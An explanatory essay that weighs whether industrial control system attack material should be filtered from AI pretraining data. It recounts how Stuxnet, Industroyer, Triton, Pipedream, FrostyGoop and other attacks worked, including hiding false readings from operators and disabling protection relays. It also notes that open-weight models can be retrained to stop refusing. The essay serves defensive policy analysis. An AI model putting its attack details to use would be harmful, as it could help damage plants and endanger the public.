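# Filtering industrial control system attack material out of AI training data

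## Industrial control systems, pretraining filters and the argument for combining them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to information technology (IT), which handles data. The main branch of OT is industrial control systems (ICS), the controllers, operator screens and networks that run a plant, power grid or pipeline. Attackers sometimes target these systems to cause physical damage. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that reportedly destroyed uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility.

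Some of the code from such attacks is public, as is much analysis of how they worked. Lamb, Fasano and Ortiz of Sandia National Laboratories noted in *Advanced Malware and Nuclear Power* (2019) that exploits for industrial equipment were available from both open and commercial sources. Companies train language models on text from across the internet, which can include this material. A developer who does not want a model to learn it can remove it before training, as some have already tried to do with knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. Material on industrial attacks may be an unusually good candidate for this filtering, because an attack can do severe physical harm and few people need the knowledge for defence.

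### How a control system runs a pumping station

In a simple water system, a station pumps water from a well up to a tank above a town. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level the operators have chosen. When the water drops too far below the set point, the PLC starts the pump, and when the tank is full, it stops the pump. The pump motor is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. In other plants, the actuators may be valves, switches or breakers. The sensor, controller and actuator form a control loop. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, a typical system contains many loops, which run continuously in cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes.

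People interact with the loop through two other machines. The operator screen, or human-machine interface, shows the water level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and lets an operator change the set point. The engineering workstation is a computer where an engineer writes the PLC's instructions and loads them into the controller, and so can change what the PLC does when the tank is full. Many stations have no staff on site, so a remote control centre collects their readings by radio, telephone line or cable, perhaps every few seconds or once a minute, and sends back new set points.

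If a control failure could hurt people, plant owners often add a safety instrumented system. This is a separate controller, with its own sensors and valves or switches, whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. These systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A plain pumping station would more likely have something simpler, such as a pressure switch that cuts power to the pump. But if the station also treated its water with chlorine gas, a separate controller that shut off the gas when a detector registered a leak would serve as a safety instrumented system. Designers traditionally kept these systems physically apart from the ordinary controls so that one failure could not disable both, but some newer products let the two exchange data.

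Industrial equipment also stays in service longer than office equipment and is harder to update. NIST gives the usual lifetime of OT components as 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, against three to five for IT. An office can restart a misbehaving server, but a utility often has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Vendors and plant owners have to test each security update thoroughly before anyone installs it, and some old systems no longer get updates at all. A publicly described flaw can therefore remain unpatched in working plants for years, and an old document about it can remain useful to an attacker.

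### The two stages of an industrial attack

Security specialists commonly split an industrial attack into two stages, getting into the network and then producing a physical effect. This model comes from *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. It builds on a 2011 model by Lockheed Martin analysts that described intrusions into office networks as a chain of steps. Assante and Lee thought that chain was a good foundation but a poor fit for attacks tailored to industrial equipment, which have a second chain of steps.

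The first stage resembles espionage. The attacker researches the target, gains access through a phishing email or a stolen login, and then moves through the network gathering information. This takes ordinary IT skills, even when the target is a water utility, and much of what the attacker wants to know about the plant is stored on the company's office network. An attacker can sometimes skip this stage because some owners connect industrial equipment directly to the internet.

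In the second stage, the attacker develops a capability for one plant, tests it on identical or similar equipment, and only then uses it. Testing may mean buying the same controllers. Development and testing can leave a long gap between the two stages, and defenders have little chance of noticing this work because it happens elsewhere.

An intruder who has reached the pumping station's PLC could probably stop the pump. The town would draw down its tank, the operators would notice, and somebody would drive out and run the station by hand. To do lasting damage, the intruder would need knowledge that isn't about computers: how this pump and these pipes behave under strain, what protective devices the designers fitted, and what the operators would see in the meantime. Assante and Lee argue more generally that engineers shape each control system around its process, so an attacker needs extensive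 knowledge of both to affect the process in a planned way.

In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), Green, Krotofil and Abbasi called this knowledge "process comprehension" and defined it as an understanding of the characteristics and components that keep a service running safely. They built a small test installation from equipment that real utilities use and worked through what an attacker would have to find out. No single device provided all the information. A controller identifies its inputs and outputs by address, and an attacker may need several other sources to establish that a given address is, say, the second valve. Physical effects are also harder to hide than an intrusion into an office network, where the intruder can erase log files. Operators can see when a plant malfunctions, so a targeted attack usually needs an extra element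 to stop them from responding. Green and colleagues found it hard to believe that an activist with only public tools and exploits could manage all this. They thought the missing knowledge comes mostly from hands-on work in real facilities.

Attacks on industrial equipment can also require knowledge of physics. Lamb and colleagues argued that without understanding centrifuges, Stuxnet's designers would have found it nearly impossible to work out how to wear down the rotors. But they expected this barrier to fall, because attackers were starting to share code and build malware from interchangeable parts. An attacker who obtains working code also gains some of its makers' knowledge.

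How much process knowledge an attack requires depends on its aim. Assante and Lee rated simple disruption as much easier than manipulating a process by design. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) also places the difficulty in preparation, but challenges the view that an attacker must always combine many sources of information. The attacker in that study wants only to destabilise a process quickly, with limited knowledge of it, and the researchers tested their method on a simulated chemical plant. "An attack on an industrial control system" can therefore mean stopping a pump or wrecking a plant, and a document with enough information for the first may be of little help with the second.

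### Pretraining filters and open-weight models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns broad knowledge of the world from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later training turns the model into something like a chatbot. Developers apply a pretraining filter to the text before pretraining begins. The filter scores each document for the unwanted subject and removes those that score above a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons, which works in two steps because a training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents. A keyword search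 that takes little compute lets most documents through, and a small trained classifier judges only those that contain several of the listed terms. A filter can also act on single tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model processes, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

Filters matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can block a request, close an account or repair a fault. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release, and cannot recall the weights. Anyone with the skill and the computers can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then pass the altered copy on to people who have neither. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation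 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that much of the safety work has to move back to the training data. A user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Tse and colleagues also warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, and that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capability.

### The argument in five premises

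For the argument that follows, attack material is code or text whose main use is to make an industrial controller misbehave or fail. Engineering documentation is the manuals, protocol descriptions and software libraries written for people who build and run plants. The argument runs:

1. A filter can recognise attack material and tell it apart from engineering documentation.
2. The harm that attack material could enable is severe.
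3. Few defenders would lose much if models did not know it.
4. A model trained without it stays ignorant of it.
5. That ignorance holds attackers back.

Therefore attack material is an unusually favourable target for a pretraining filter.

A simple inequality shows how the premises work together. Let *H* be the harm that a successful attack would do, Δ*p* the amount by which filtering lowers the probability of such an attack, and *C* the cost of filtering. Filtering is worthwhile if

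Δ*p* × *H* > *C*.

The severity of the harm determines *H*, and defenders' losses are part of *C*. Δ*p* depends on both whether the model stays ignorant and whether its ignorance hinders attackers. If the model soon recovers the knowledge, or if attackers do just as well without its help, Δ*p* is close to zero and the product of Δ*p* and *H* stays small even when *H* is enormous. The filter's accuracy in recognizing attack material affects both sides of the inequality. Each piece of attack material it misses reduces Δ*p*, and each harmless or useful text it removes by mistake (collateral removal) adds to *C*.

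Researchers can test whether a model stays ignorant by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, trying to restore the missing knowledge through further training, and comparing the two. The amount of further training needed is a measure of the model's tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesized that knowledge a model could not learn in pretraining would be much harder for an attacker to draw out later. They called their goal a "robustly ignorant" model.

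The effect on attackers is also an empirical question, but it is harder to settle. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more likely an attacker is to succeed with the model than without it. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, an attacker could still read the public documents directly, paste them into the prompt, or recruit an engineer. Testing the model alone cannot measure how often attackers would do this or how well it would work.

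The premises about severe harm and about defenders mix fact with value. The factual questions are what an attack could do to a town's water supply, how many people defend industrial systems, and what they ask of language models. Measurement can't settle whether a grave but improbable harm is "severe" in the sense the argument needs, or how many defenders still count as "few". Two people could accept the same estimates of *H* and *C* in lives, money and hours of lost work and still disagree about which is larger, because they weigh a death against an hour of work differently.

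Recognition is mostly a technical problem, and the test is whether a classifier sorts documents as an expert would. But somebody has to choose the classifier's threshold, and that choice is a value judgement. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got different balances between safety and usefulness by moving the threshold up or down. Their curves show the trade-off at each setting, but not which setting to choose. Choosing which subject to filter is also a value judgement, because a filter removes whatever its makers have "deemed unwanted", in the words of *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse the methods of AI safety.

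The conclusion also goes beyond claiming that filtering would be worthwhile, because "unusually favourable" implies a comparison with other subjects. Weapons biology is the natural comparison, since most of the published work on filtering dangerous knowledge concerns it. The other close comparison is ordinary exploit code for office and consumer software. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion by arguing that weapons biology satisfies them equally well or better.

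## The attacks on record and the knowledge each one took

Few attackers have written malware for industrial systems. *A Brief History of ICS-Tailored Attacks* (Brodt, 2023) counts seven families between 2010 and 2022, some of them used mainly for spying or gaining a foothold. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team counted FrostyGoop, which attackers used in 2024, as the ninth. The evidence about what an attack requires therefore comes from a handful of cases. Governments were probably behind most of them, and investigators had to use the code left behind to infer much of what the attackers knew and wanted.

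*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study of Stuxnet by a German control-system specialist, divides such an attack into three layers: the IT systems through which the malware spreads, the control systems it manipulates, and the physical equipment it damages. Getting through the IT systems takes general intrusion skill, manipulating the control systems takes controller knowledge, and damaging the equipment takes plant knowledge. Controller knowledge covers particular makes of controller and the protocols, or message formats, that industrial machines use to exchange readings and commands. Plant knowledge covers a single site and corresponds roughly to what Green and colleagues called process comprehension.

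### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Its centrifuges at the time were an obsolete European design that, according to Langner, Iran never managed to run reliably. Rotors broke so often that Iran's engineers had added an unusual protection system, which isolated failing machines while the rest kept running.

Stuxnet came in two main versions. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, found that the earlier version was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. It interfered with valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The later version, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010, changed the speed of the rotors. An earlier Symantec report, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), described the final goal as making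 controllers behave as the attacker wished while hiding the change from the plant's operators. The pressure attack was hidden more carefully, and while it ran, the control-room screens showed readings recorded during normal operation.

The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than the usual rate of breakage, and Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet could have been the cause. *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (Hemsley and Fisher, 2018) reported that some observers believed the malware had damaged as many as a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. Langner was more cautious, because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected,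 and the trouble international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause.

Langner also doubted that the attackers wanted to destroy the plant. In the summer of 2010, Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so destroying all the working machines at once would have delayed the programme by no more than the two years he estimated Stuxnet had. The rotor-speed version also left the protection system alone, although its makers already had the code to interfere with that system. Langner concluded that they meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and leave Iran's engineers baffled by what looked like poor reliability. He treated Stuxnet as an American operation, citing the senior officials who had described it to the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger. Press reports have also named Israel as a partner.

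The attackers needed all three kinds of knowledge. For the intrusion, the later version used four unpatched flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. It reached the plant on contractors' laptops and USB sticks. On the controllers, the attackers misused functions that the manufacturer had built in on purpose, rather than exploiting undisclosed flaws, so they had to understand the products thoroughly.

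The attackers knew the plant at Natanz in remarkable detail, and the pressure attack closely matched its arrangement of valves and sensors. Langner argued that they must have tested their code on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones respond quite differently. A test plant like that is out of reach for criminals and terrorists. The close match also made the attack fragile, because Iran changed the number and grouping of its centrifuges over time, and such a change would have made the attack useless. Stuxnet eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world, but it shut itself down wherever it did not find the exact software and equipment it targeted.

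Little of that plant knowledge was public, though more than you would expect for a secret facility. Langner reconstructed parts of the plant from official photographs and film, including pictures of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit that showed the operators' screens. Those pictures appeared too late to have helped with the first version, but they show that an owner can reveal details of a plant by accident.

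Langner estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who wanted publicity could avoid that expense.

### Industroyer and the Kyiv blackout

The first confirmed cyberattack to cut off electricity took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. In the final step, the attackers took over the operators' screens remotely and manually opened circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect parts of a grid. They used no specialised industrial malware for this step. Lee, who heads the industrial-security company Dragos, and Conway, of the SANS Institute, both helped investigate the attack. They recalled in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that it hit three utilities and more than 50 substations, where a grid switches and transforms power. Utility crews restored power within six hours because they still knew how to run the equipment manually,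 but the utilities worked without their automation for almost a year.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, the malware Industroyer, which Dragos calls CrashOverride, did the switching itself. It cut off about a fifth of Kyiv by attacking a company that transmits high-voltage power between regions. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching materials, puts the lost supply at about 200 megawatts. The power came back after a little more than an hour. Hemsley and Fisher's timeline mistakenly gives 225,000 affected customers for this attack, which is the figure for the 2015 attack.

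Dragos' 2017 report on the malware, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, attributed it with high confidence to a group with direct ties to the hacking team Sandworm. Investigators and US indictments have since placed Sandworm in Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. UC Santa Cruz (2024) also named a Russian intelligence agency when it announced a study of the malware by its own researchers.

According to Lee and Conway, Industroyer did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. This saved time in the last step of the attack, but the attackers still had to break in and move through the company's network first. Grooten (2019) noted in *VB2018 paper* that they did this with standard methods that rely on tools already present on the victim's computers.

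*A Tale of Two Industroyers*, by Salazar, Castro and colleagues, gives the most detailed evidence of what the attackers knew about the controllers. The researchers ran the malware in a simulated control room and substation and recorded what it sent to the equipment. Industroyer could use four different grid protocols, but it departed from the published standards in several ways. One of its modules worked on the make of device that the Ukrainian company used but on none of the others the researchers tried. They inferred that the attackers had tested it only on equipment they knew the victim owned. Industroyer may therefore have depended on one company's devices accepting its mistakes, even though it looked like a general weapon against power grids.

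The code that investigators recovered was missing some plant knowledge. Two of the four modules could search for equipment themselves, but the other two needed a separate file that listed the targets. Without those files, Salazar and colleagues could not tell which breakers the attackers had chosen or what they had tried to do with them. Anyone reusing the code against another grid would have to draw up a new list.

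An attacker who knows how to open a breaker also may not know what will happen next. When Salazar and colleagues simulated attacks on a model of a large North American grid, opening every breaker that a single company controlled did not always cause a blackout. The result depended on how much of the grid the company ran and what its breakers disconnected. Dragos said in 2017 that adding new protocols to Industroyer would not be enough to turn it against another industry, because the attackers would also have to understand that industry's processes.

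### The dispute over Industroyer's aim

The attack took a lot of work but caused only an hour's outage, and analysts have disagreed about what the attackers were trying to do. Dragos first suggested that it might have been a proof of concept. ESET, the Slovak security company that first analysed the malware, listed possible effects ranging from a simple outage to cascading failures and damaged equipment. In *Anatomy of an attack*, a detailed study, Dragos researcher Slowik (2019) called the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done.

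Slowik later argued that the outage was only the first step of the attack. In addition to the program that opened breakers, the attackers had one that erased files to slow the recovery and another meant to disable protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when too much current flows through it. He thought the attackers expected the company to restore power in a hurry without noticing that this protection was gone, so that a surge could damage the transmission equipment. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* gives Dragos's estimate that the outage could then have lasted months or longer. The relays stayed on because of errors in the code, and the attackers compromised fewer control systems than they had intended.

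The relay tool is the best evidence for this reading, since it would have added nothing to a short demonstration. But the attackers' plan is inferred from the order of their steps, and Dragos described damage only as their most likely intention. Slowik also accepted that other safeguards in the grid might have prevented the damage even if the tool had worked. It seems more likely than not that the attackers meant to cause damage, but their ability to do so is unproven.

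The tool relied on a flaw in the relays that was already publicly known. A state-backed team could read about the flaw in public documents and had a real target for it, yet still wrote an exploit that did not work.

### Triton

In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton, also known as Trisis and Hatman. It was the first known malware written specifically for such systems. Lee and Conway attributed "lethal intent" to its makers. In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware.

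The attack failed because it triggered a plant shutdown, which led to the malware's discovery. Lamb and colleagues thought the malware could otherwise, in theory, have kept spreading and manipulated the plant into an accident. But disabling a safety system can hurt people only if a pressure or temperature also goes out of bounds, either by chance or because the attackers have tampered with the ordinary controls. To cause an accident on purpose, the attackers would have had to know which conditions were dangerous in that plant and how to bring them about. The shutdown came before they had shown whether they knew this.

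The attackers knew a lot about the controller. The manufacturer had not published the protocol that engineers' computers use to communicate with the safety system, so the attackers worked it out themselves. Lamb and colleagues concluded that the attackers must also have had physical access to a controller of the same make, on which they could test their malware. Public documents would have been of limited use to them in 2017. Such documents would be more useful now, because analysts have published studies of the malware and its code has leaked.

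### Industroyer2 and Pipedream

Two more industrial tools became known in April 2022, a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Operators at a Ukrainian power company discovered the first, Industroyer2, on 8 April. Dark Reading's *6 Malware Tools Designed to Disrupt Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributed the attack to Sandworm and reported that Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped it before it did any damage. According to README's *Back-to-back industrial cyberthreats alarm global energy sector*, the attack nearly cut off electricity for two million people.

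Industroyer2 was narrower and better made than the original. It used one protocol instead of four, and Salazar and colleagues found that it followed the published standard much more closely. Its makers had written the targets into the program, apparently 68 circuit breakers in three substations, so they must have studied the company's network before they finished the malware. The researchers pointed out that the narrower design may also have been a way to hide the attackers' other abilities from investigators. The target list is of little use to anyone else, because it describes only those substations.

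The makers of Pipedream instead built a toolkit for many kinds of equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that it could find, compromise and control certain industrial devices, without attributing it to a country. Dragos, working with an undisclosed partner and several US agencies, found the toolkit before anyone had used it in an attack. Lee and Conway called it the first reusable tool that could disrupt or damage equipment across industries. Its makers first intended it for liquefied gas and electricity transmission, but Lee and Conway expected it to work in almost any industrial setting because it relies on built-in functions and on software components that many manufacturers share.

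They thought this removed an old form of protection. For decades, plants differed so much that attackers had to start over with each one, but owners have since standardised their equipment for sound business reasons. Lee's company sells defences against such tools. No one has seen Pipedream run in a victim's plant, so the claim about its reach rests on analysis of the code. Daniel Kapellmann Zafra, a Mandiant analyst, made a more modest claim in Dark Reading, saying that attackers can adapt newer tools to some extent and use them against more than one target.

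Pipedream would let its users take over many makes of controller, which might be enough to stop production at a wide range of sites. They would still need knowledge of the plant to cause planned physical damage.

### The October 2022 attack on a Ukrainian substation

Six months after Industroyer2 failed, Sandworm caused an outage with hardly any specialised malware. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the attack for Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. The attackers were in the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access for up to three months to the computer that supervised its substations. On 10 October, they used the control software already installed on it to send commands, probably to open circuit breakers. The power went out the same day Russia began several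 days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the affected city.

Security specialists call this "living off the land", which means using the victim's own tools instead of specially written ones. Defenders looking for suspicious programs may overlook such an attack, because the orders to the breakers come from software that is supposed to send them. It is also quick to prepare. Mandiant thought that Sandworm might have developed the industrial part in as little as two months, and had it ready about three weeks before using it. Stuxnet's makers had spent at least two years on their first version.

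Mandiant did not recover the commands the attackers sent and could not determine how they first got in. Sandworm also carried out part of the operation poorly. Two days after the outage, it used file-erasing malware on the company's office network but left the control computer untouched, even though it had already tried to remove other traces there. Mandiant suggested that separate teams might have failed to coordinate.

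This attack still required all three kinds of knowledge, but the attackers could get them more easily. It depended mostly on intrusion skill. The attackers had to know the control software's command language, which the manufacturer documents, and Mandiant's investigators consulted that documentation to explain the attack. The attackers did not need to build a model of the grid from outside, because the substations' breakers were already connected to the system they had entered. They may not have cared exactly what each breaker did, if any outage during the missile strikes served their purpose.

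Mandiant concluded that Russia could probably develop similar attacks on control software from other manufacturers. A pretraining filter aimed at attack material would do little to hinder them, because the text useful for developing them is ordinary engineering documentation.

### FrostyGoop

In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat in freezing weather. The attackers used FrostyGoop, malware that communicates with equipment through Modbus, an old, openly documented protocol common in factories and utilities. According to Unit 42, their commands caused heating controllers to give inaccurate measurements and malfunction, and the company needed nearly two days to fix the problem. Unlike the Ukrainian grid attacks, this one has no firm public attribution.

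FrostyGoop required much less controller knowledge than Triton, because the Modbus specification is public and many ordinary programs already use the protocol. The malware can send commands to any device that accepts Modbus over a network. Unit 42 detected more than a million such devices exposed to the internet during one month in the autumn of 2024. Exposure alone does not make a device an easy target, because an attacker who knows only that it uses Modbus can't tell whether it runs a boiler or a meter in an empty building, or which settings matter.

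The attackers in Lviv must have known enough to choose heating controllers and upset their readings. Bursting a pipe or destroying a boiler would have taken far more knowledge, and nothing suggests that they tried. They aimed simply to disrupt the heating, which required little knowledge of the plant but was harmful enough in midwinter.

### What public documents could have supplied

The table compares the attacks by the knowledge each one required. The last column shows what an outsider could have learned from public documents at the time, whether or not the attackers used them.

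| Attack | General intrusion skill | Controller knowledge | Plant knowledge | Available from public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Unpatched Windows flaws, stolen certificates, infected contractors | Thorough understanding of one manufacturer's products | Detailed layout of Natanz, tests on working centrifuges | Product manuals, scraps of the plant's layout |
| Industroyer, 2016 | Standard methods | Four grid protocols, used with errors | List of target equipment for some modules | Protocol standards, the relay flaw |
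| Triton, 2017 | Enough to reach the safety system | Unpublished protocol, access to a real controller | Hazards of one chemical process, if the aim was an accident | Little of what mattered |
| Industroyer2, April 2022 | Enough to reach the utility's control network | One grid protocol, used well | Breakers in three substations | Protocol standard |
| Pipedream, found April 2022 | Unknown, never used | Several manufacturers' devices and shared software | None on record | Manuals and protocol descriptions |
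| Sandworm, October 2022 | Months inside the network | Command language of the control software | Mostly available through the system itself | Manufacturer's documentation |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Enough to reach the heating controllers | One open protocol | Which devices and settings to disturb | Protocol specification |

General intrusion skill is the easiest of the three to learn from public sources, but hardly any of those sources concern industrial equipment. Removing every document about Stuxnet or Triton from a training set would not change what a model knows about phishing and stolen passwords.

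Plant knowledge is the hardest to find in public. Lamb and colleagues thought that the makers of Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton most likely gathered theirs with separate espionage malware. One known example of such malware is Havex, which its operators hid in industrial suppliers' software updates to collect data from the customers' networks. Some attackers don't need espionage because they have inside knowledge. In 2000, a man with a grudge against the local council in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a laptop and a radio transmitter to interfere with about 150 sewage pumping stations over three months. The utility's own engineer, cited by Hemsley and Fisher, considered such insider attacks very hard to prevent.

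Langner thought standardisation would weaken this barrier. An engineer who understands the control system of one power station can apply most of that knowledge at another station with the same product, and an attacker could hire such an engineer instead of training hackers to run a plant. He also expected programmers to package Stuxnet's techniques into tools that much less skilled people could use. Pipedream, which appeared nine years later, is the closest recorded example of what he described, though its makers were skilled. Industroyer's trouble with unfamiliar devices gives some reason to doubt his view.

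Public text could therefore make the most difference to an attacker's knowledge of controllers, and much of that text is engineering documentation, such as the Modbus specification. Attack material adds examples of working code and explanations of how someone used normal functions to cause harm. This mainly saves labour when the protocol is open. But Triton's makers had to work out a protocol from the equipment, and for protocols like that one, the published analyses and leaked code contain knowledge that the manufacturer never put in a manual.

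## Which documents a filter would have to recognise

The first premise is that a filter can distinguish attack material from engineering documentation. Public material about industrial attacks ranges from programs that crash a controller to newspaper stories about blackouts, and a training set mixes it with manuals and software libraries. The table sorts these documents into five grades, starting with the ones an attacker could use most directly.

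| Grade | Typical document | What an attacker gets | What a defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack code | An exploit for a controller, or a tool that bundles many exploits | A ready program, if the target has the right equipment and the right flaw | A way to test equipment and detection products |
| Reconstructed malware code | Readable code that someone recovered from a captured program | Methods from a real operation, sometimes for protocols that no manual describes | A sample for writing detection rules and repeating the attack in a laboratory |
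| Technical dissection | An analyst's detailed account of how a piece of malware works | An explanation of how its makers solved each problem | Knowledge of which equipment to protect and which signs to look for |
| Advisory or narrative report | A government warning, a case history, a news story | Ideas about targets and methods, with few details | Affected products, warning signs and fixes |
| Engineering documentation | A manual, a protocol standard, a software library | The normal commands, some of which can also do harm | The same commands, for daily work |

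Both grades of code are attack material when judged by their main use, while advisories and engineering documentation are not. Technical dissections are harder to classify because most of their readers are defenders, but a good one can explain an attack well enough for a skilled programmer to rebuild parts of it.

### Public exploits and hacking tools

An exploit is a program or set of instructions that uses a flaw to get past a security barrier. In *Examining ICS/OT Exploits*, a study for Dragos, Baines (2021) counted nearly 600 freely available exploits for flaws published between 2010 and April 2021. Fewer were strictly industrial, because Baines included remote-access products and some Windows flaws that matter in plants but also exist in ordinary offices. Almost 30% of the exploits needed conditions that made them potentially useless in a plant, such as an operator clicking on a malicious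 link. Dragos knew of attacks on 54 of the flaws, which Baines considered a minimum because few companies can see what happens on their controllers.

Researchers at companies and universities wrote nearly half of these exploits. Many security companies rely on such code to develop and improve their products. Baines saw both good and bad for defenders in the 2020 drop in new exploits, and said the net effect was heavily contested.

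Some tools also do more than exploit a single flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Public ICS Hacking Tools Make It Easier to Launch Attacks*, the security company FireEye was tracking nearly 100 industrial hacking tools in 2020. About half of them either found industrial devices on a network or exploited software. FireEye thought the tools helped attackers make up for missing knowledge, but also recommended that plant owners use them to assess risks in a test environment. It was also tracking hundreds of separate exploit modules, most of them for two commercial products. Those modules are less likely to appear in text from the open web.

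A filter that detected only program code would miss some exploits. Baines counted as an exploit anything that lets a low-skilled attacker quickly get past a security barrier, including a reasonably clear description in prose. Some controller exploits also don't depend on a programming error, because many controllers have few security features. Baines noted that an attacker can disable a controller simply by using one of its normal functions, such as a restart. Such an exploit may look almost the same as a maintenance script.

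### How Triton's code became public

Captured code can end up on the open web even when most of the people handling it want to keep it private. This happened with Triton, the malware that reached a Saudi plant's safety system in 2017. CyberScoop's *Trisis has mistakenly been released on the open internet* reported this, citing three people familiar with the investigation.

On 29 August 2017, someone probably connected with the investigation uploaded the Trisis malware's main program to a public malware-scanning service. The public did not learn of the attack until 14 December, when FireEye's Mandiant team described it, according to TechTarget's *Trisis ICS malware was publicly available after attack*. The main program needed a library of supporting functions to communicate with the safety controller. FireEye and Dragos had access to the malware but chose not to share the library because of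 the damage it might do.

On 22 December, an employee of Schneider Electric, which makes the controller, uploaded the library to the same scanning service. The company said this was normal industry practice, meant to let security companies analyse the malware. A third party asked Schneider Electric to take the file down, and it was gone within 24 hours. By then other people had copied it and posted it elsewhere. Sam Curry of the security company Cybereason told SC Media, in *Trisis nation state authored malware leaked onto internet*, that researchers need to share such files but that sharing is very hard to undo.

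CyberScoop's sources said the leak had "lowered the barrier" for advanced groups that wanted to build their own destructive malware. They did not think an ordinary hacker could easily use the leaked code to its full potential. Anyone reusing the code would still have to break into a plant and write new code to make the safety system do something.

Defenders gained from captured code too. Dark Reading's *Researchers Release Free TRITON/TRISIS Malware Detection Tools* describes work by a team from the security company Nozomi Networks and Marina Krotofil, one of the researchers who wrote about process comprehension. They spent a year studying and re-creating the attack, then released free tools for detecting it. At the same event they simulated how an attacker could use the malware destructively, so their work also came close to a technical dissection.

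The leak matters for pretraining because Triton's makers wrote much of it in Python, and people can often turn compiled Python files back into readable code. That code can enter a training set as text, which a compiled program usually cannot. The leak shows that reconstructed industrial malware exists on the open web, though it doesn't prove that any model has trained on Triton.

### Why the maker's intent is a poor guide

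A developer might try to borrow a definition from people who classify industrial malware. According to *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025), Dragos counts a program as ICS malware if it contains functions for working with industrial equipment or software, if its makers designed it to harm industrial sites, and if it works. Only nine programs had met all three conditions by June 2025.

The condition about intent is the difficult one for a pretraining filter, which has only the document. Dragos analysts also consider who the victim was, how the program reached them and which group used it. After Dragos reported on FrostyGoop, the malware behind the heating outage in Lviv, people asked why it counted as malware when published research programs that also attacked equipment through Modbus did not. Dragos could point to an attack on a real city, but a language model could learn much the same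 from FrostyGoop as from a research program that sends the same commands.

Wylie also described a program that Dragos found in 2023 and called the IoT Exploit Tool. It contained more than a thousand public exploits for cameras, routers and other devices, including about 175 for industrial products, and partly supported 19 industrial protocols. Its makers had disguised some of the code, which both criminals and ordinary software companies do. They had also recorded when each flaw became public, which is more useful for planning repairs than for breaking in. Dragos concluded that it was probably a tool for testing defences rather than malware. Wylie added that new evidence from a trusted partner, such as a link to an attack group, could reverse that judgement, in which case the same code would be classed as malware.

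Sometimes even the outside evidence is thin. CosmicEnergy, Russian software that can switch power-grid equipment on and off, was publicly available for years after a Russian user uploaded it in December 2021. According to Dark Reading's *CosmicEnergy Malware Emerges, Capable of Electric Grid Shutdown*, a comment in the code made its origin even less clear.

A filter would therefore work better if it judged a document by what it teaches rather than by why someone wrote it. By that standard, the IoT Exploit Tool and CosmicEnergy both belong with attack code. So does much well-intentioned research, though, and removing that research has drawbacks.

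Some malware that does harm in industrial plants contains no industrial knowledge. Wylie's example is IOControl, which attackers put on more than 400 devices, including fuel-management equipment. It could steal data, run commands and erase storage, but it would have worked on almost any small computer running Linux. Wylie suggested asking whether code needs an industrial environment to be effective. IOControl does not, so a filter for industrial attack material could reasonably leave it in the training data.

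### Hard cases

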